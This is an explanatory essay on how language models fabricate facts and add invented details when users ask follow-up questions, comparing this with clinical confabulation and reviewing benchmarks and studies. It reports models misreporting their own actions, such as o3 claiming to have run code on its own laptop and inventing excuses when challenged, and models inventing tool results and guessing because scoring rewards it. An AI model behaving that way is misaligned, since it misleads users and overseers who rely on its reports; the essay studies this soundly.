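# Escalating fabrication in AI models under follow-up questions, compared with clinical confabulation

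## What fabrication and confabulation mean, and what a model sees of its own earlier answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state things as fact without any basis. When a user asks for more detail, a model may add details that also have no basis. Similarly, some patients with brain damage or severe memory loss give false accounts of their past, sometimes in elaborate detail, without intending to deceive. Doctors call this confabulation, and several researchers now use the same word for the behaviour of models.

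In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether afternoon naps help violinists learn new pieces, and the chatbot replies that a 2014 study found a clear benefit. When the user asks how many violinists took part, the chatbot says there were sixty-four, all conservatory students. When the user asks who ran the study, it names Lindqvist and Marsh. No such study exists. The first reply contains a fabrication, which is a specific claim that a model or person presents as fact without any supporting knowledge, record or observation. The sample size and the researchers' names are elaborations, which are new unsupported specifics added to an earlier fabrication in reply to a follow-up question.

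### What the model has in front of it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, express this as a product, in which the probability of a whole passage is the probability of each word given all the words before it:

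p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The text to the right of a bar is the context, which a model reads before writing its next words. In a chat, the context includes the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. By the time the user asks who ran the violin study, the context already includes the 2014 finding and the figure of 64, and nothing in the format marks either as invented.

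The model keeps no running memory of the conversation apart from this text. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as independent and stateless, so the developer's software has to supply the earlier messages again every time. A fresh session, a new conversation in which the model cannot see its earlier replies, therefore begins without Lindqvist and Marsh. (Some products do carry stored notes about the user from one session to the next.)

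When a model answers a follow-up question, it has the text of its earlier answers but no record of the computation that produced them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If any one of those attempts had been followed by another question, the model would have had only one date in the conversation, with no sign that another run would have produced a different one. Its internal values could still carry some trace of the original uncertainty, because it processes the earlier text afresh at every turn.

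Many recent models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a setup in which the visible text of each step carries over to the next but the reasoning tokens are discarded. If the model had noted in its hidden reasoning that the citation in the first violin reply was a guess, it would no longer see that note when asked about the sample size, though it would still see the confident sentence.

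Some other companies let a model see its earlier reasoning. Xiaomi MiMo's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* requires developers to send that reasoning back in later turns once the conversation includes tool calls, which are steps where the model runs a search or another program. The service rejects requests that leave it out. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, documents a "preserved thinking" setting that keeps reasoning from previous turns in the context. So only some systems prevent a model from rereading its own reasoning. Experiments would be needed to show whether a model that can reread its doubts withdraws more of its fabrications.

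### Why a model answers when it does not know

The context explains how a fabrication reaches later turns, but not why the first one appears. In November 2025 Kalai's group asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the name of an investment fund whose initials do not match, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A person who had no idea would normally have asked where the letters came from.

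Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. One concerns pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text by processing a huge amount of it. Models seldom get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, but a model still learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it can supply a date even for a birthday that never appeared in its training text.

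Their proof turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them errors drawn at random. Let the model's own probabilities do the sorting, so that a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv ("is it valid") for the share of statements that this procedure puts on the wrong side. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

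err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated: it compares the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold with the share of training text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model whose probabilities missort 20% of birthday claims should thus produce false ones at least about 40% of the time. A related theorem ties the error rate to facts that occur exactly once in the training data, for instance in a single obituary. If a fifth of birthday facts are of that kind, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

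This result applies to pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of how people write. The theorem also assumes that the conversations in the training data contain no errors. A chat in which the assistant has already invented a study breaks that assumption. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in such cases but do not derive how much higher, so the theorem explains the 2014 study better than it explains Lindqvist and Marsh.

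The other part of the explanation concerns the training that follows pretraining, which is supposed to teach a model to hold back when it is unsure. But developers compare their models on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, much as it does on a multiple-choice exam. Of ten influential benchmarks the group examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit.

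The 2026 paper measures the incentive using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 49% correctly. With a one-point penalty for each error, it scored 5%, which implies that it answered about 44% of the questions wrong and declined about 7%. The researchers then had the model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard cut wrong answers to about 14%, but it also cut right answers to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard it. The safeguard also reduced both wrong and right answers for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

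Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. But when the stated penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard still guessed too often and finished below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. The experiment shows that common scoring rules favour models that guess. The paper also argues that these rules caused the guessing in the first place, which is a reasonable inference about how companies select models, but it does not test this directly.

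### Rival uses of "confabulation"

Most of this literature uses the term "hallucination." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. Psychiatrists object to the word because in their field a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice that nobody else hears.

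In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", which they define as producing a false memory without intending to deceive and without recognising that the details are incorrect. They think the word suits models better because it suggests neither perception nor consciousness, though they concede that fewer people know it. Their case against "hallucination" is good, but their case for "confabulation" is weaker than they allow. A false memory presupposes someone who remembers, and "no intention to deceive" is informative only about a speaker who could have had such an intention. They also compare current models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right one, and human oversight to the missing hemisphere. They base this comparison on clinical writing about the hemispheres, not on experiments with models.

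A more cautious version came three years later from a group at the University of Groningen. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, set model errors beside psychiatric symptoms one by one. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke, where there is at least a sound signal to misread, and they use "confabulation" for chatbots. In patients, they write, confabulations are false memories that fill gaps, most often in dementia or in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder usually due to a lack of vitamin B1. The patient typically believes them. (Clinicians divide them further, for instance by whether a question provoked them.)

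A patient who confabulates has lost the record of an event, whereas a model's gap is something missing from its training data or poorly encoded in its parameters. Models have no memory of lived episodes and no executive control to fail. The likeness therefore lies mainly in observable behaviour, since both fill gaps and tend towards a coherent account, and de Boer and colleagues describe the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different. They call a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data misinformed, and do not count the error as confabulation.

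Computer scientists have also given "confabulation" technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer a confabulation if it is "both wrong and arbitrary". An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices among words. The definition excludes consistent errors learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. It suits the paper's aim of catching errors by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the meaning of the answer changes. Later papers have followed this definition. For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent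 across repeated generations.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) gives "confabulation" almost the opposite meaning to the one in Farquhar's paper, which Yarin Gal of Oxford also co-wrote. Kim and colleagues start with a wrong answer, then vary the wording of the question (up to 30 paraphrases), the instructions and the settings for the random choice of words, without retraining the model or giving it hints. If any variation yields the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does but the model admits uncertainty at least once, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty. They call it a confabulation only if the model answers wrongly and without hedging every time.

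In Farquhar's paper, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. Farquhar's group considers the wrong answer a clear example of confabulation. Under Kim's test it cannot be one, because the model also gave the correct answer. The four definitions split differently over a misconception copied from training text, but they agree on the invented birthdays, provided that no rephrasing of the question produces the right date.

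| Behaviour of the model | Smith and colleagues | De Boer and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on some runs, wrong on others (sotorasib) | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Different wrong answers, never the right one and never hedged (the birthday, if rephrasing does not help) | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
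| Same confident error however the user asks, learned from false text | Confabulation | Misinformation | Excluded | Confabulation |

Researchers even classify the same stock example differently. De Boer's group illustrates confabulation in models with an old trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah). Kim's group uses the same question to explain semantic illusions, which it distinguishes from confabulation.

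Kim's test has practical value because errors that survived every rephrasing proved much harder to repair, but it is somewhat less direct evidence of what a model knows. With only two plausible variants to choose from, a model that did not know what sotorasib targets would guess correctly about half the time, and the test would count the fact as accessible. The researchers checked that their paraphrases contained no hints, but that does not rule out lucky guesses. The labels also depend on the instructions. In tests on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 36% of wrong answers counted as confabulations, errors that looked both confident and incorrigible, and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions in the set invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations dropped to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

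Because "confabulation" is used in so many ways, it has only its clinical sense here: a false account given without intent to deceive, usually by a patient with impaired memory. The corresponding word for models is "fabrication", which about 40% of researchers preferred in an earlier survey cited by Kim and colleagues. A model fabricates when it gives an answer it has no support for, even if the answer is true. A lucky guess at a birthday is therefore a fabrication, while a falsehood that the model accurately reproduces from its training text is an ordinary error. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside the model, as the sotorasib answers show. Questions about a study that does not exist avoid this difficulty, because nobody can have a record of its sample size.

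## Whether models add detail to a fabrication when asked for more

A chatbot asked how many violinists took part in the invented 2014 study can reply in four ways. It can repeat the fabrication without adding to it ("the study found a clear benefit"), or elaborate by supplying a number. It can also contradict itself, for instance by saying that the participants were pianists, or withdraw the claim that the study exists. These categories can overlap, because changing the violinists to pianists also adds a detail. Some evasive replies are elaborations too. "The paper does not report its sample size" makes a new claim about a paper that does not exist. "I don't have the sample size" adds nothing false, although it does not correct the claim that the study exists.

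Saying that a model escalates a fabrication is a stronger claim than saying that it elaborates on one. A model escalates if it supplies unsupported details more often when its own fabrication is in the context than when it meets the same question in a fresh session. Counting the false details in a conversation cannot establish this, because each extra question gives the model another chance to invent something. The made-up figures below illustrate the problem with three models that each answer four follow-up questions.

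| Invented model | Chance of an unsupported detail per question, fresh session | Chance per question, after its own fabrication | Average number of unsupported details after four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 1.2 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 2.4 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 2.4 |

Model A invents a detail 30% of the time, whatever came before. The share of its conversations containing a false detail therefore rises from 30% after one question to 76% after four (1 − 0.7⁴), even though nothing carries over from one answer to the next. Models B and C average the same number of false details, so nobody could tell them apart by reading their conversations. It takes the fresh sessions to find out that only Model B escalates and that Model C just guesses often.

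The fresh sessions are needed because fabrications cluster on subjects the model knows little about, which skews any comparison between conversations that began with a fabrication and those that began with an honest answer. Suppose half the topics are obscure and half familiar, and the model invents details on 60% of questions about obscure topics and 10% of questions about familiar ones, again with no carry-over between answers. It will then invent something in the second answer 53% of the time after a fabricated first answer, and 25% of the time after an honest one. These rates differ only because conversations that begin with a fabrication are more often about obscure topics. A sound comparison therefore keeps the topic and the question fixed and changes only what the model sees of its own replies.

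Even the fresh session has a complication. "Who ran it?" means nothing there, so the researcher has to write the study into the question ("Who ran the 2014 study showing that naps help violinists?"), and now the user is the one asserting that the study exists. This comparison measures whether a model adds more to its own falsehood than to the same falsehood from somebody else. The researcher could instead keep the conversation and swap the fabricated reply for an honest one before asking the follow-up. That would measure the effect of having the fabrication there at all, though a question about a study the model has just disowned is an odd one. (Some benchmarks, such as *MM-Snowball* (2026), have the user plant the falsehood deliberately, which makes them tests of leading questions.)

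*MedBench v5* (2026), a benchmark for medical models, separates different kinds of fabrication more fully than most benchmarks do. It has one set of measures for starting a fabrication, such as inventing a lab value when the record contains none, and another for carrying it into later turns. It also reports a ratio for new fabricated explanations that appear after the testers introduce a contradiction. But the measures for carrying a fabrication forward cover both claims that merely persist and claims that the model reuses as premises, and only reuse is close to adding detail.

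### A court case and a laptop that did not exist

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York court. A lawyer for an injured airline passenger asked ChatGPT for cases on whether an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline for suing it. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion of June 2023, ChatGPT supplied several cases that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and the passenger's lawyers cited them in a filing. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find these cases. When the court ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had written.

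By then a case name and a citation had grown into a judicial opinion under the names of real judges, with a plaintiff, a procedural history and references to other cases that did not exist. The opinion contradicted itself, opening as a wrongful-death claim by the representative of George Varghese's estate and then becoming the story of Anish Varghese, a passenger who lost his seat to overbooking. Judge Castel called its legal analysis gibberish and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case became public only because the lawyers relied on the result, so we can't infer from it how often this happened to other users.

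Two years later, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, deliberately collected such behaviour from an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in hidden text before it answers (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*). Human testers and an AI agent playing the user produced more than 1,000 conversations, which the researchers searched for odd behaviour. The model had no tool for running code, but in 71 conversations it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer. When users pressed for specifics, it added details about the laptop, for example that it was a 2021 MacBook Pro.

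In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large random prime number. o3 gave a number and wrote that it had tested it. When asked how, it named the software and showed made-up output, including timings, although no program had run. The user then pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. o3 replied that it had found a prime but miscopied it, and that the original was lost because it had already closed the program.

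These transcripts are direct evidence of elaboration because the model fabricated an action and, when the user asked about it, added specifics that it could not have had. The testers steered conversations towards behaviour that looked suspicious, so 71 out of 1,000 is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would see this. The study also did not compare the replies with fresh sessions, and the model might also have mentioned the MacBook to a new user who opened with "What computer do you use?"

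Chowdhury and colleagues offered several explanations. Some apply to language models in general, such as guessing learned in pretraining and a tendency to go along with the user's assumptions. Others are specific to reasoning models. OpenAI trained the written reasoning of its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever output earns a reward. If the reward depends on a correct final answer, a model earns no reward for admitting that it cannot run a program. A model trained with code tools might also act as if it still had them when a developer leaves them out. Finally, they suggested that because the model's earlier reasoning is discarded, it cannot see how it produced the number, so it produces a plausible account when a user asks.

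The researchers found that o-series models claimed more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that they had used a code tool. That fits the explanations specific to reasoning models, but the two families differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the explanations separately. Discarding the reasoning would lead a model to give false accounts of its method whenever a user asked about it, whether or not its previous answer contained a fabrication. This means o3 could behave like Model C in the invented table.

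### Error rates over three turns

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, early 2026) reports the rates that these cases lack. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the model being tested answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

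In law, research and medicine, an automated judge built on GPT-5-mini extracts individual claims and looks up the cited sources, in full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not fully support the claim. The researchers scored up to five claims per reply in 100 conversations per subject, or at most 1,500 claims for each model in each subject. In programming, they scored all 200 conversations and counted a whole reply as hallucinated if it contained even one nonexistent package, function or argument. To check the judge, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from the research questions. The judge's labels matched their consensus 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

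Across all turns and subjects, the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60% without web search and 30% with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, the averages were 54% and 38%. Partly supported claims counted as hallucinations, so these figures include careless summaries of real papers as well as outright fabrications.

The rates generally rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, an effect that other researchers call self-conditioning. As evidence they counted how many of the incorrect references from the first turn came back later in the same conversation, using the research questions:

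| Model | Incorrect references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning mode | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

The benchmark reports the share of claims that are wrong, so the rise cannot come merely from models making more claims. It could still come from changes in the questions. The instructions for legal follow-ups call for specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, and a specific question about precedent may be harder than the broad one before it. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the error rate in programming fell over the three turns, although the model had the same access to its earlier mistakes. Fan and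 colleagues suggest that programming conversations begin with broad requests to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. Changing questions can presumably raise the error rate in law if they can lower it in programming.

The repeated references are weaker evidence than they seem. About 80% to 96% of the incorrect references did not reappear. Those that did show the model repeating an error rather than adding detail to it. Some might have appeared in a fresh session anyway, since a model can make the same mistake twice without seeing the first one. HalluHard documents errors accumulating over a conversation, but it does not isolate cases in which a user asked about a fabrication and the model added to it.

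The benchmark gives some idea of where invented details appear. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode got the reference wrong in 28% of claims, but what it said about the contents lacked support in 74%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 39% and 84%, and web search reduced these to 7% and 30%. The researchers think that titles recur across the web, while the details of a paper mostly appear only in its full text. A user who asks for more about a paper, even a real one, is therefore asking for the kind of information models supply least reliably.

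Longer answers can also increase the number of false claims without changing the error rate. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on the legal questions, its error rate barely changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims that the judge could extract rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the answers contained roughly 100 more false claims. GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, which was enough to reduce the number of false claims as well, from about 590 to 380.

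### Niche items and invented ones

In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known things and others about things the researchers had made up. The real items included papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. The invented ones included a paper on "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" and a mountain called Everbriar. The researchers could compare both kinds with the same question templates only in art and research. In those subjects, models gave false answers more often about the little-known items and were more likely to decline when the item did not exist.

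The researchers suggest that a real but obscure paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented paper leaves none. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

The finding bears on escalation because a fresh-session comparison tests whether a model declines to discuss an invented study that a user brings up but supplies a sample size for one it invented itself. The benchmark does not make that comparison, and its invented items, such as Mount Everbriar, may be easier to recognise than a model's own because researchers made them up. A model's fabrications consist of words to which it assigned a high probability, so it may treat Lindqvist and Marsh more like an obscure real study than like a researcher's invention. An experimenter would do best to collect a model's own fabrications and use those in the fresh sessions.

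### Invented pasts

Identifying a fabrication usually requires checking that the thing described does not exist. No check is needed when a model describes its childhood, because it never had one. Chen (July 2026) calls such inventions self-confabulation in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, a study of how chatbots present themselves to users over long conversations.

Chen's first attempt to measure invented personal histories found almost none. In the test conversations, users sought support from the model, which gave it little reason to talk about itself. Chen then switched to prompts in which a user described a real-life experience and asked the model to respond in kind. With these prompts, a reasoning model invented a personal past in about 40% of turns. The inventions included pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a specific mother. They appeared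 about as often in the model's reasoning (39%) as in its visible replies (36%), so the reasoning was no more truthful than the replies.

With a plain assistant prompt the rate was 22%, so role-play instructions were not solely responsible. Telling the model that it had no past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%, but an unrelated placebo rule did not have this effect. The model could therefore readily avoid the behaviour when told to.

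The 22% figure is a warning about baselines, because a model may produce specific false details about itself when a user invites them, even with no earlier fabrication to build on. Chen did not ask follow-up questions, such as the dog's name or the mother's job, so the study measures how often such a fabrication begins and how strongly that depends on the invitation. It would be a convenient starting point for testing elaboration, because every added detail would be false by definition.

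### Interrogating simulated people

The closest research to sustained questioning about invented details is on persona agents, language models set up to act as particular people, for example to stand in for survey participants. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST took their method from a declassified 1954 CIA report on Hungarian secret-police interrogations. The report recommends asking connected follow-up questions, confronting the person with outside facts, and asking for the same story again.

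Each interrogation had 50 main turns. It began with ten standard questions about matters such as age, work and family. GPT-5 then asked 40 questions, each drawing on what the agent had already said. Another model picked out checkable claims, such as whether a university offers a course. The questioner searched the web for evidence and asked the agent to confirm that the search had found the right thing. The interrogation ended with the ten standard questions again. The researchers tested eight groups of agents this way, with ten personas in each, along with 63 real people.

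Some of the answers are pure elaboration. When asked for the official website of East Town Heritage Tours, one agent gave an address built from the company's name, but the web search found no such domain. Another agent gave its spouse's legal name, later said that the spouse had died in October 2004, and later still said they had married in June 2018. The contradiction appears only when all three answers are combined, so shorter tests miss it.

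How often this happened varied a great deal between groups:

| Group | Turns with a substantive answer | Later turns contradicting earlier ones | Turns with a checkable claim | Confirmed claims refuted by web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 86% | 6% | 51% | 5% |
| Character.ai | 81% | 25% | 66% | 21% |
| Human Simulacra | 74% | 12% | 52% | 11% |
| Nemotron | 71% | 3% | 44% | 3% |
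| DeepPersona | 62% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 38% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

The agents from Character.ai, a commercial chat service, gave checkable facts more often than real people did, and got more of them wrong. The Twin 2K 500 agents almost never contradicted themselves, but they gave a substantive answer to fewer than four questions in ten. A low contradiction rate may reflect how little a model said rather than how consistent it was, so any count of elaborations should appear alongside a count of refusals and evasions. As the human row shows, honest people also contradict themselves now and then under long questioning.

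Kim, Im and colleagues also asked the ten standard questions again in fresh sessions. DeepPersona agents gave matching answers 92% of the time, Character.ai agents 55%, and agents from a system named Consistent LLM 31%. Removing the random choice of words and shuffling the questions lowered the last figure to 15%. A test of escalation would need a similar comparison, but this one covers only basic facts such as age and occupation. The researchers did not use fresh sessions to repeat the follow-up questions that drew out the tour company or the marriage date.

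These results are also difficult to apply to ordinary chatbots. Developers tell a persona agent to play a person, usually from a short profile, so the agent is to some extent expected to invent missing details such as a spouse's name or a home town. The invented website is a clearer failure because the agent presented it as a fact about the outside world. PICON shows that extended questioning can draw out false and conflicting details from persona agents, but not how readily a chatbot with no assigned role would produce them.

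### Tests of newer models

HalluHard tested models from late 2025, and several newer models have since replaced them. Published results suggest that the newer models do less of the kind of fabrication that Transluce found in o3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing), describes earlier Claude models inventing tool calls and their results. On prompts that tested for this, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing them 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

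The trend continues in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic found this model less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But when it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Such a model may rarely make up inputs or actions but still have many opportunities to make up facts, such as a nonexistent study. These results measure how often fabrications appear, and a developer could improve them without changing what happens when a user asks for more detail.

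Single-turn tests have the same limit. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* found that models fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited, even though they had real search results. The models were not then asked what the missing pages contained.

Something like escalation occurred in one documented session with a model from the second half of 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 helping to analyse the results of a research project in September. The model gave accurate tables of figures, but it also misdescribed what one of the project's scripts did and treated the paper as lacking a test instrument. About fifteen minutes after the mistake about the script, it produced a ranked list of ways hostile reviewers might attack the paper, based on a structure it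 had never checked. It presented the false parts as confidently as the measured numbers. The model admitted that it had made these things up after the user noticed inconsistencies, challenged it and checked the source documents instead of trusting its assurances. This session, reported by the user involved, shows that a recent model can still build on its own unverified claims, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

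The most useful design for the comparison comes from an experiment on arithmetic. Earlier researchers had given models school mathematics problems a few details at a time, and all 15 models did worse than when they saw the whole problem at once. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words? (2026)* repeated this setup but deleted the model's earlier replies from the context, leaving the user's messages. Performance partly recovered. In some of the conversations that improved, the model, with its replies kept, had invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through several later turns to a wrong answer.

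Chen removed turns in a similar way, for a different purpose. In conversations that had shifted a model's stance towards the user, removing the turns responsible returned the stance to its earlier level, while leaving them in produced almost no recovery. Both experiments changed the history and kept the later questions the same, but neither asked a model to say more about something it had made up. A researcher could test this with the violin study by asking for its sample size once with the fabricated reply in the context and once without it.

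## How an earlier false statement makes later ones more likely

The formula that gives the probability of a passage word by word also works for whole replies, and it shows how a fabrication can affect later answers. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be three questions that a user has settled on in advance, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the model's replies. The probability of the three replies together is

P(r₁, r₂, r₃ | q₁, q₂, q₃) = P(r₁ | q₁) × P(r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂) × P(r₃ | q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃)

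The model conditions both later answers on its first reply, so if that reply is false, both answers depend on a falsehood.

Consistency pressure is the rise in the probability of a statement that comes from its agreeing with what the model has already said. For a statement s that agrees with an earlier reply r, it is the difference

P(s | conversation including r) − P(s | same conversation with r hidden)

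The difference can also reflect other influences, such as the length or tone of r, so r's replacement should resemble it in every other respect.

Suppose the user asks the chatbot from the violin example three follow-up questions. The hypothetical percentages below give the chance that the chatbot invents an answer instead of admitting it has none.

| Follow-up question | Earlier replies hidden | All earlier fabrications visible | Consistency pressure |
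|---|---|---|---|
| How many violinists took part? | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Who ran the study? | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Which journal published it? | 30% | 85% | 55 points |

The chatbot invents all three details about 3% of the time when the replies are hidden (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and about 38% of the time when they are visible (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.85). In the second case, the probability of invention rises with each question because the chatbot predicts its next answer from text that includes the details it has already invented.

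The pressure to repeat a particular detail can be much stronger than the pressure to supply any detail at all. Before the chatbot answers the first follow-up, sixty-four might have a probability of 1%, since many other sample sizes are plausible. Once the chatbot has written sixty-four, it will almost certainly give the same number if the user asks again.

A guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how abruptly a model's answer can become fixed. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had produced identical text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time, yet its later answers were spread across the ten options. It therefore had not yet made a choice. When the researchers wrote into the context that the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of its probability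 on that option. When the model had made a choice of its own, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of the continuations. An invented sample size is probably similar, in that nothing determines it until the model writes it down.

### Why agreement becomes more probable

One explanation is that models learn from coherent text. Writers who mention a study usually go on to describe it, and they rarely say that it does not exist. A model trained to predict such text will favour details that fit what came before. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) adds another explanation, exposure bias. During training, a model predicts the next word of other people's text, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. It therefore gets little practice at recovering from them.

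Models also imitate patterns in the context. If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next word without being told to, an ability called in-context learning. A run of wrong answers could serve as examples in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, propose this as one reason why earlier errors make later ones more likely.

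A model's predictions may also depend on what kind of speaker seems to be talking. Imagine that 80% of speakers are careful and make up a tenth of the specific details they give, while the other 20% are careless and make up seven tenths. The chance that a speaker's first detail is made up is 22%. After one made-up detail, the chance that the speaker is careless rises from 20% to 64% (0.14 ÷ 0.22), and the chance that the next detail is made up rises to 48%. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe models as drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

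These explanations predict different errors. Training on coherent text should mainly produce falsehoods that fit the earlier one, such as a sample size for the violin study. Imitation and inference about the speaker should also produce unrelated errors, such as a wrong date in an answer about the French Revolution later in the same conversation. Both of these explanations require something in the context to mark the earlier answer as wrong or careless, but the model might be unable to distinguish a fluent fabrication about an obscure subject from an accurate statement.

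### Wrong answers with false reasons

Zhang and colleagues gave the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed twelve flights and asked whether some series of them led from one city to another. The correct answer to every question in the second and third sets was no. Justifying a wrong answer in any of the sets requires a specific reason that is easy to check, such as a factor, a senator or a flight.

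GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98%. On the questions about primes and flights, this committed the models to an answer before they had done the necessary work. According to results in complexity theory, which rest on standard but unproved assumptions, a model of this type cannot reliably solve such problems in the computation that produces a single token. GPT-4 got 83% of all the questions wrong, and ChatGPT 60%.

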